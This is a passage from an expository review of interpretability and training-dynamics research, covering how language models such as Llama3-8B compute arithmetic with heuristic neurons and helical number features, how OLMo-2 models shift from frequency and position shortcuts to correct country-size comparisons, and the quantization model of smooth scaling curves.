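To find the components that matter, the researchers gave the model "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations by copying the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the final position. Simple classifiers could recover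 the answer reliably only from the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the MLPs in the second half of the network must do most of the calculation.

Each neuron in these MLPs is active on certain inputs and, when active, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. That vector can raise the scores of particular output tokens. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds to subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8, and raises the scores of 192, 384 and 288, among others. Some neurons respond to a single operand, for example when the first number is even or within a certain range. Many of these don't directly raise the scores of the right answers, but later neurons can use the information they add.

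A few rules together can produce an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one neuron slightly raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

### Evidence that the rules produce the answers

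To test whether they had found the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages over many prompts. They then compared the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, and scaled the result so that 0 matches the model with everything averaged out and 1 matches the intact model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. They tested only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the circuit may leave out whatever causes the model's mistakes.

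For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 over 16 layers, were enough to keep this figure high. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule: a range, a remainder, a digit pattern, two equal operands or, for division, a small set of answers. To test a neuron against a rule that fitted 1,000 prompts, for instance, they took the 1,000 prompts that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60% fitted the rule.

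This is more demanding for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the first number would score about 50% for "the first number is even", but only about 10% for "the first number ends in 8". With hundreds of possible rules to try, some of the looser matches may be accidental.

Ablation gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons matched to one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It generally fell less on other prompts. The model still got most of the answers right, partly because other rules also raised the scores of the correct answers and partly because some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their rule.

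For each prompt, the researchers also selected neurons whose rules fit its numbers and answer. Disabling these neurons lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The labels therefore help predict which neurons a calculation depends on, which would be unlikely if most of the matches between neurons and rules were accidental.

On average, more neurons matched the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong than the prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer.

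### A gradual history without its beginning

Nikankin and colleagues then tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, checking every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final model's rule-following neurons appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of another mechanism that could produce the answers without those neurons.

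The analysis starts at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. By then the model had trained on nearly 50 billion tokens, 16% of its total. The analysis therefore misses the initial rise in accuracy and any mechanism that appeared and disappeared before that point. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would also miss most of the detail of an abrupt change, since induction heads form in a small fraction of that time.

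On these prompts, the finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division is less impressive than it looks, because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0. We therefore can't tell from Pythia's training history whether rules consolidate in a model that masters arithmetic. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right and still seemed to rely on narrow rules, but Nikankin and colleagues examined only the finished model.

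Rules that accumulate gradually could still produce a sharp rise in accuracy. Suppose there are 600 possible answers, each new rule eliminates half of those that remain, and the model guesses among the rest. Its accuracy would be about 5% with five rules, 21% with seven and 85% with nine. A model that gained rules at a steady rate would look incapable for a long time and then improve quickly, even though no rule contributed more than any other.

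In this example, the probability of the right answer rises as steeply as accuracy, so switching to that continuous score would not remove the jump. But the loss would fall by 0.69 with each added rule. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition could have come from this kind of growth, without a new algorithm.

### Waves for size and waves for digits

These models represent numbers in a more orderly way than a list of unrelated rules suggests. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. (This is a different team from Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who studied addition of longer numbers.) The model got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

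They separated its internal activity into slow waves, which rise and fall over a wide range of numbers, and fast waves, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The small network that learned modular addition used waves in a similar way. A slow wave can indicate roughly how large the answer is. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with a period of 10 helps identify the last digit. When Zhou and colleagues filtered out one kind of wave, accuracy depended on where they removed it:

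| Removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Fast waves | 98% | 78% | 27% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. The model therefore combined a rough estimate of the sum with exact information about the last digit.

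Pretraining on ordinary text seems to give models the number representations that this method uses. A smaller GPT-2 model trained on addition from scratch got 54% of the test sums right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings (the initial vectors for each number token) from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

They also found that every wrong answer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in their test was off by a multiple of 10, and suggested that these models use the same method. This is weak evidence, because someone who adds in columns and forgets a carry is also off by a multiple of 10.

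Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism, and point out that Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model finetuned on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, partly answer that objection. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without finetuning, on sums of numbers up to 99. They modelled each number $a$ as

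$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

where the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. With a single period, this is an ordinary helix: the number moves steadily along its axis and completes a turn every $T$ steps.

To check that GPT-J uses this helical structure, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. Patching in the fitted helix raised the right answer's score 86% as much as patching in the model's own vector. Removing the helix from the model's vectors did about as much damage as removing the vectors entirely.

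Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the modular addition network does. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the addition itself. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

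They also got much higher scores from the older models, 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia, after adding instructions to the prompt. Their problems used smaller numbers, which explains some of the difference from Nikankin and colleagues' results, but these models can probably do more than prompts without instructions show.

Waves in a model's number embeddings are weaker evidence than these interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in training text. A strong wave with a period of 10 means that numbers ending in 8, for example, have a different average vector from those ending in 7. If the vectors within each group vary much more than the averages do, the groups overlap and the wave is little help in telling them apart. An LSTM, an older kind of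 network, had a stronger wave than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear classifier could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance.

The large models passed this stricter test. Fu and colleagues could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from the embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The information that an orderly method needs is therefore available in models much larger than Llama3-8B, but this doesn't show that the models use it to add.

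### One rule in many settings

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They followed 36 + 59 through an approximate copy of the model built from more interpretable parts. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and gives 5 as the last digit of the sum. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught at school.

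The rule for 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums, including in tables, astronomical measurements and a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of that volume, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this rule with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. These examples are selected successes, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

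Llama models also seem to reuse their rules across formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats and tended to follow the same types of rule in each. By contrast, Elhelo and colleagues found that a model often stored the facts they studied separately for different question formats.

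When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that failures come from how the shared neurons respond, not from separate circuits for each format. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already present, so the transfer may have carried over the finished answer. The result is better evidence that the formats share a way of expressing the answer than that they share the whole calculation.

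### When cooperating rules amount to an algorithm

The rule-based and wave-based accounts can describe the same neuron. If a neuron follows a wave that peaks at every sum ending in 8, Nikankin and colleagues' method could label it as a digit-pattern rule. That label doesn't show whether the neuron is part of a coordinated set covering all ten last digits or a collection with gaps. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) says that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

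A more useful test is whether the method still works on longer numbers. Combining the last digit with a rough estimate gives the right sum only if the estimate is off by less than 5. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 100, but only about 0.0005% for a sum near a million. Column addition has no such limit, because it repeats the same small step however long the numbers are. A well-coordinated set of rules could therefore be exact for every sum below 200 and still not be a general algorithm for addition. None of these experiments tested the models on numbers long enough to show whether their method is general.

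Tokens that contain several digits make column addition harder to learn. Each step has two million cases when every number up to 999 has its own token, compared with only 200 when each token is a single digit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models might work differently if they read one digit at a time, as Kantamneni and Tegmark note Google's Gemma-2-9B does.

Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition alone and found that the way numbers are split into tokens affects what a model learns. When each number took several tokens, the models had to compute sums modulo 1,000 for each output token, and they developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the representations depended on the training procedure. Models may therefore have the least need for a general algorithm on short sums with one-token answers.

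The same question arises for OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves. Researchers can read the state of the board from its internal vectors, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that it uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than a simple program that follows the rules of the game.

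A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 arrangements can make a move legal. For 75% of these, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected either that arrangement alone or several that allow the same move. Some of the network's other rules are wrong in certain positions, and later layers correct the errors. Disabling the detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so each contributes little. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

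In a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one reader objected that any algorithm looks like a mass of local checks when a network carries it out in parallel. For example, each part of a standard circuit for adding binary numbers does only a trivial logical operation. Borrowing from complexity theory, the reader proposed that a set of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them, for inputs of any size.

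By that standard, some of OthelloGPT's rules might qualify. The later study *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines a family of rules with one template, which specifies a square, a direction and the number of pieces to flip on the way to it. Another commenter pointed out that working out the board one move at a time could take up to 60 steps, far more than eight layers allow, so parallel rules may be close to the best this network can do.

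Researchers can write down a template that the network may not have learned. If the network learns the rule for each square separately, it can get most squares right and still fail in a rare position. OthelloGPT's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, an error that a simple program for the game would never make.

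## Comparing countries, where larger models move from shortcuts to the correct rule

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a general algorithm replaced Pythia's many arithmetic rules. On an easier task, deciding which of two countries is larger, the bigger OLMo-2 models seem to move from shortcuts to the correct rule during ordinary pretraining. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this change at four model sizes and reproduces it in small models by altering the training data. This is some of the best evidence of consolidation in language models, but it comes entirely from the models' answers, and one of the shortcuts weakens but does not disappear.

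### Three strategies for one question

A model that has to say whether France or Brazil is larger could compare their areas, about 0.55 and 8.5 million square kilometres, and answer Brazil. It could also name the country that it has seen more often. France appears about 212 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining text and Brazil about 67 million times, so this shortcut gives France. Or it could always name the country in a given position, such as the first. Reversing the question separates the two shortcuts:

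| Strategy | "France or Brazil?" | "Brazil or France?" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the more frequent country | France | France |
| Name the first country | France | Brazil |
| Compare the true areas | Brazil | Brazil |

Choosing the country that is mentioned more often is a fairly good shortcut, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The correlation between area and mentions is 0.62 on logarithmic scales. If both quantities were roughly bell-shaped on those scales, this shortcut would give the right answer about 71% of the time. Choosing by position in the question gives the right answer exactly half the time, because Chan and colleagues ask about every pair in both orders. A model that switches from frequency to position therefore gets worse at the task.

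To find out which strategy a model is using, they fit a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint, whether those choices are right or wrong:

$$\hat{p}(\text{first country}) = \sigma\left(b + w_F \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_V \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two countries' mentions in the training text so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their true areas, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The constant $b$ represents any preference for a position. Chan and colleagues tried other predictors, such as population and economic output, but the three used here gave the best fit.

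They then remove one term at a time and refit the regression. If the full regression predicts 90% of a model's choices and the version without $b$ predicts 60%, position has a drop-one score of 30. The strategy with the highest score is dominant at that checkpoint.

These scores favour position somewhat. If a model always named the first country, the regression without $b$ would predict only about half of the model's choices, so position would score close to 50. If a model compared areas perfectly, the regression could still predict about 71% of the model's choices from frequency, so area would score only about 29.

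### How much task data a small model needs

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, going twice through about a billion tokens of mostly natural text. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from natural text alone. The researchers therefore replaced a small share of it with sentences that name the larger of two countries, and trained three models with different random seeds for each share:

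| Share of task sentences | Position shortcut | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | brief | appears at about step 2,500 |
| 1% | never dominates | appears within 1,000 steps |

Training lasted 7,560 steps. In all four conditions, the frequency shortcut was strongest at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000.

The models needed somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1% task data to stop using the position shortcut. The settings tested were a factor of ten apart, too far to show how sharp that threshold is. The models below it may also have seen too few examples, since 0.01% is about 5,000 sentences at roughly 20 tokens each, and there are 23,220 possible pairs of countries.

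More training doesn't always help below such a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many of the facts a model could reproduce. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. At 20%, it still reproduced almost none after 16 times as much training, which showed it each biography about 3,000 times. The number of memorized facts also jumped at a certain model size when the mixture was fixed. The jumps appeared in the loss as well, so exact-match scoring did not create them. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

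They explain the thresholds by competition for limited capacity. In a simplified version, each unit of capacity that a model spends on biographies reduces its loss on them by $k$. Its loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $AM^{-\beta}$, so each extra unit spent there helps less than the one before. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, they are worth learning only when

$$r\,k > (1-r)\,\beta A M^{-\beta-1}$$

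The right-hand side shrinks smoothly as the model grows. Once it falls below the left, the next unit of capacity is better used on biographies than on web text. A narrow ability can therefore appear suddenly at a certain size even if smaller models could represent it just as easily. The theory describes a model that makes the best possible use of its capacity, which real training does not guarantee.

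### Evening out the frequencies

In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the task data at 0.1% and changed how evenly the text mentioned different countries. In the ordinary mixture, the most frequent country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least frequent. They reduced that ratio to 11 by selecting passages and evening out the task sentences. The frequency shortcut nearly disappeared, and the correct rule appeared earlier and became stronger than in any other mixture they tried.

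Because the researchers changed the data themselves, the result is causal evidence that data affects which strategies appear. Losing the frequency shortcut is expected, since a model can't favour the more frequent country if all are about equally frequent. The faster learning could mean that the shortcut had been delaying the correct rule, or that the models benefited from reading more about rarely mentioned countries. The selected passages also cover different subjects from ordinary text, a confound that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

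When models compared people's birth years, evening out the task sentences weakened the frequency shortcut more than evening out the natural text did. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because natural text mentions people much less often than countries.

### From 1 to 32 billion parameters

The OLMo-2 models trained without any added task sentences. Chan and colleagues examined 26 checkpoints of each model, using three wordings of the question. All four models started with the frequency shortcut and then moved to position, but only the two largest went further:

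| Parameters | Strategy after the frequency phase | Final accuracy on country area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | position until the end | 60.9% |
| 7 billion | position until the end | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | position, then the correct rule from about 1 trillion tokens | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | position, then the correct rule from about 400 billion tokens | 84.5% |

The final scores rise fairly steadily with model size and don't look like a case of emergence, but the strategy behind them changes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the opposite can also happen, with scores jumping while the underlying improvement is smooth.

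Accuracy during training is just as misleading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68% after 17 billion tokens but 46% after about 100 billion. We would expect this drop if the position shortcut had displaced the more useful frequency shortcut.

The 13-billion-parameter model reached the correct rule after training on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the 32-billion-parameter model, so the two had used about the same amount of computation. The 7-billion-parameter model had used roughly twice that amount by the end of its training and still relied on position. Computation alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

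Chan and colleagues conclude that the two smaller models lack the capacity for the task. But a model with 163 million parameters learned it from a few added sentences, so the rule would easily fit into 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues' account fits this better, since smaller models may predict the training text better by using their capacity for other things when comparing countries rarely helps. The result could also be due to luck, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, because each size was trained only once.

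### Eighteen variants of the task

Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, including the populations of US states, the release years of films and the endowments of universities. They asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each, which gives 18 variants. After 9 billion tokens, the model's dominant strategy on 15 variants was to choose the more frequent name. These 15 included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The early preference for frequent names is therefore unlikely to be partial knowledge of the answer.

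The first public checkpoints come several billion tokens into training, so Chan and colleagues also retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model for its first 1,000 steps. Frequency was already dominant at step 200 on seven of the nine comparisons.

Later in training, the variants diverged. Some skipped a phase, and on some the model never reached the correct rule, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order. Asking each question in both orders gives a more direct view of the position shortcut than the regression does:

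| Comparison | Training tokens | Same position both times | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's birth years | 84 billion | 72.6% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Films' box office | 1 trillion | 42.6% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| Universities' founding years | 1 trillion | 35.0% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Universities' student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Countries' areas | 5 trillion | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

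By the end of this stage of training, the model rarely relied on position when comparing countries by area, but it still did so for more than a third of the pairs when comparing student numbers. It also favoured the last name for birth years but the first for box office. If the model had learned one general procedure for comparing quantities, one might expect the shortcut to fade on every task at about the same time. These differences suggest that the model moved from the shortcut to the correct rule separately for each task, although it may also know less about student numbers than about areas.

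### Whether the rule replaces the shortcuts

A model could score well on these questions by memorizing which country is larger in each pair. To check this, Chan and colleagues trained a small model on a mix containing 1% task data but left out all sentences about 4,644 of the 23,220 pairs. On those pairs, true area came to predict the model's choices about as well as it did on the pairs in the training data. This rules out memorization of pairs as the main explanation. But each country appeared in many other comparisons, so the model could have learned a rough rank for each one without knowing its area. The OLMo-2 models had no such held-out pairs, though their training text probably compares few random pairs directly.

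The larger gap is that Chan and colleagues did not look for a circuit. A regression can show that true values predict a model's answers without showing how the model reaches them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* illustrates the problem with questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. In one Qwen3 model, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% of the variation in the model's preferences. The true ratio of the lengths explained 69%, which would look like good evidence for the correct rule if tested alone. When the two lengths were nearly equal, the cues still explained 76% and the true ratio only 2%.

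Better evidence would come from changing the values inside the model. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that judged which of two people was born first. They found a direction in the models' internal vectors that tracked birth year, and shifting one person's vector along it changed many more answers than shifting it in a random direction. The difference was much smaller for the latitudes of places, where the model they tested was close to guessing. Their measure counts any changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction, so it shows that the models use this information but not that they compare it correctly. Nobody has repeated the test on OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after the correct rule appears.

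The frequency shortcut also remains after the change. Late in training, Chan and colleagues' small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. By contrast, the network that learned modular addition lost its memorized solution almost completely.

Finished models show the same mixture. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare rivers, cities and other things, and separately asked for the numbers being compared. The models' own numbers ranked the pairs correctly more often than their direct answers did. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their errors. The order in which the items appeared and how popular they were affected answers at every model size. Models with 32 billion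 parameters relied on their numbers mainly when these were accurate or far apart, while the smallest models hardly made that distinction. Larger models therefore seem to be better at choosing when to compare the numbers, but they still use the shortcuts.

A model may also stop using a general strategy after it first appears. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave OLMo-3 models addition and subtraction problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Continuous probabilities showed similar reversals. Larger models followed the general rule more often, but they still fell back on patterns in harder tests.

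Chan and colleagues tested late checkpoints about 500 billion tokens apart, so they would miss a reversal this brief. At those checkpoints, the largest OLMo-2 model stayed between 79% and 87% on country area from 1.5 trillion tokens onwards. The country question also contains no misleading pattern of earlier answers, which may make the rule more stable there.

### What word statistics leave unexplained

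Frequency also comes first when models predict ordinary text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer architectures. They tried to predict the log-probability each model gave a word using three statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the context. During training, models first matched the overall frequency of words, then shifted towards the frequency of longer sequences.

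Together, the three statistics explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This peak came early in training, when word frequency dominates and the models can do very little, so it doesn't show that language models are almost entirely simple heuristics. The fit then fell, most in the largest models, though it stayed above 50%. The largest models' benchmark scores pulled ahead during this later period. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) similarly found that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and the statistics of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion.

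A close fit also doesn't show that a model works by looking up these statistics. Any good predictor has to give common phrases high probabilities, however it arrives at them.

Even a remainder of 2% could contain important abilities, because variance depends on the size of changes in probability, not their importance. Suppose a question about France and Brazil raises the probability of "Brazil" from one in a million to 0.4, with "France" at 0.6. The log-probability of "Brazil" rises by 12.9, and simple statistics about the context could account for most of that. If the model then learns to compare areas and the two probabilities swap, the log-probability of "Brazil" rises by only another 0.4, but the answer goes from wrong to right.

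Most abilities also affect few words. Suppose an ability matters for one word in a thousand and makes the correct word 20 times as probable there, which adds 3 to its log-probability. If log-probabilities vary across all words with a standard deviation of 3, that ability accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. A remainder of 2% could therefore include 20 such abilities.

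## How many sudden steps can add up to a smooth loss curve

A language model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns every skill in a single jump. This happens if there are many skills, each matters for a small share of the text, and the model learns them at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory that also predicts the shape of the loss curve. Later researchers found signs of sudden gains beneath smooth curves. But skills that develop gradually would produce the same average curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether a model learns its skills suddenly or gradually.

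### A power law made of steps

Michaud and colleagues use the word "quantum" for a skill that a model either has or lacks, such as knowing a fact or being able to add. They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of these skills, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that skill number $k$ helps with a share

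$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions. Here $\alpha$ is positive, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over every $k$, which makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill. The loss on it is $b$ before the model learns that skill and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

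$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum covers the skills the model still lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the term on the right. The excess loss above the floor $a$ therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that the loss is 1 without the relevant skill and 0 with it. The average loss is then the share of predictions for which the model lacks the skill:

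| Skills learned | Loss where skill 60 is needed | Loss where skill 300 is needed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.152 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.076 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |

Each time the number of skills the model has learned doubles, the average loss falls by about 29%. When the model learns skill 60, the loss on the predictions that need it drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls by less than 1%.

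Two further assumptions turn this into laws for model size and data. If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ skills, and its excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, suppose that a model learns a skill only after seeing $\tau$ examples of it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_k$ examples of skill $k$, so the last skill the model can learn is the one for which $D\,p_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

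$$n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills and cuts the excess loss by 29%. Doubling the data adds only 59% more skills and cuts the excess loss by 21%, because rarer skills take disproportionately more text to learn.

Language models seem to have a much smaller exponent, which Michaud and colleagues measured at about 0.083 for the Pythia models. With that exponent, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

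The theory also suggests why some benchmark scores jump and others climb steadily. A score jumps if the task depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time. It climbs steadily if the task draws on skills that differ widely in how often they help to predict the training text. Researchers could then forecast an ability if they could estimate this frequency for it.

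### Five hundred small puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task. A network receives 100 random binary digits and a label that selects one of 500 puzzles. As in Baherwani and colleagues' digit task, each puzzle has its own three relevant digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Some puzzles are much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$.

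The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Wider networks and networks trained on more data solved more puzzles. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

The exponents matched the theory less well. If a puzzle is half as common, the theory predicts that a network will need twice as many training steps to learn it, but in the experiments it needed only about 1.75 times as many. Because rare puzzles took less time than expected, the average loss fell faster, with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps instead of the predicted 0.29. The results for network size were noisier. The researchers think this may be because a network's starting weights affect which puzzles it learns.

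These experiments show that many sudden gains can produce a power law, but they can't show that language learning works this way. Michaud and colleagues built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task, and they chose a kind of puzzle that a network can hardly learn gradually.

### Looking for the steps in language models

To look for similar steps in real text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token "monogenic" if predicting it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it depends on many.

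Enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so if a sudden drop in a token's loss counts as one skill and a gradual decline counts as many (a "polygenic" token), no single curve could contradict the theory. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating learning as smooth might be simpler, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The sudden drops could also be noise, because the researchers had only one training run at each model size.

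They also tried to identify the skills. For each prediction, they computed the gradient, which describes how changing each weight would change the loss. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient. Many clusters were coherent. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, though the numbers differed.

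If the clusters are skills, their sizes should follow the same power law as the skills' frequencies. The loss curve implies that cluster size falls with rank as a power of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, and consider the two values in rough agreement. But $\alpha$ is the slope's magnitude minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 makes $\alpha$ almost three times as large as the loss curve implies. With that larger $\alpha$, a model would need 18 times as many skills to halve its excess loss, instead of 4,200 times as many. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the researchers' puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4. The clusters are interesting examples of what a small model can do, but they hardly test the power law.

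Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined single tokens on a much larger scale. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. To the loss on each token, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(t - t_0))\big]$$

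Here $t_0$ is the midpoint of the drop, $\Delta$ is its size, $\lambda$ is its steepness, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. When Wang and colleagues aligned the drops at their midpoints, early and late ones had similar shapes. Most drops came early, and their number declined roughly as a power law. The researchers could use one average shape and the distribution of midpoints to closely reproduce how fast the overall loss fell. This worked whether they plotted loss against training steps, amount of data or model size.

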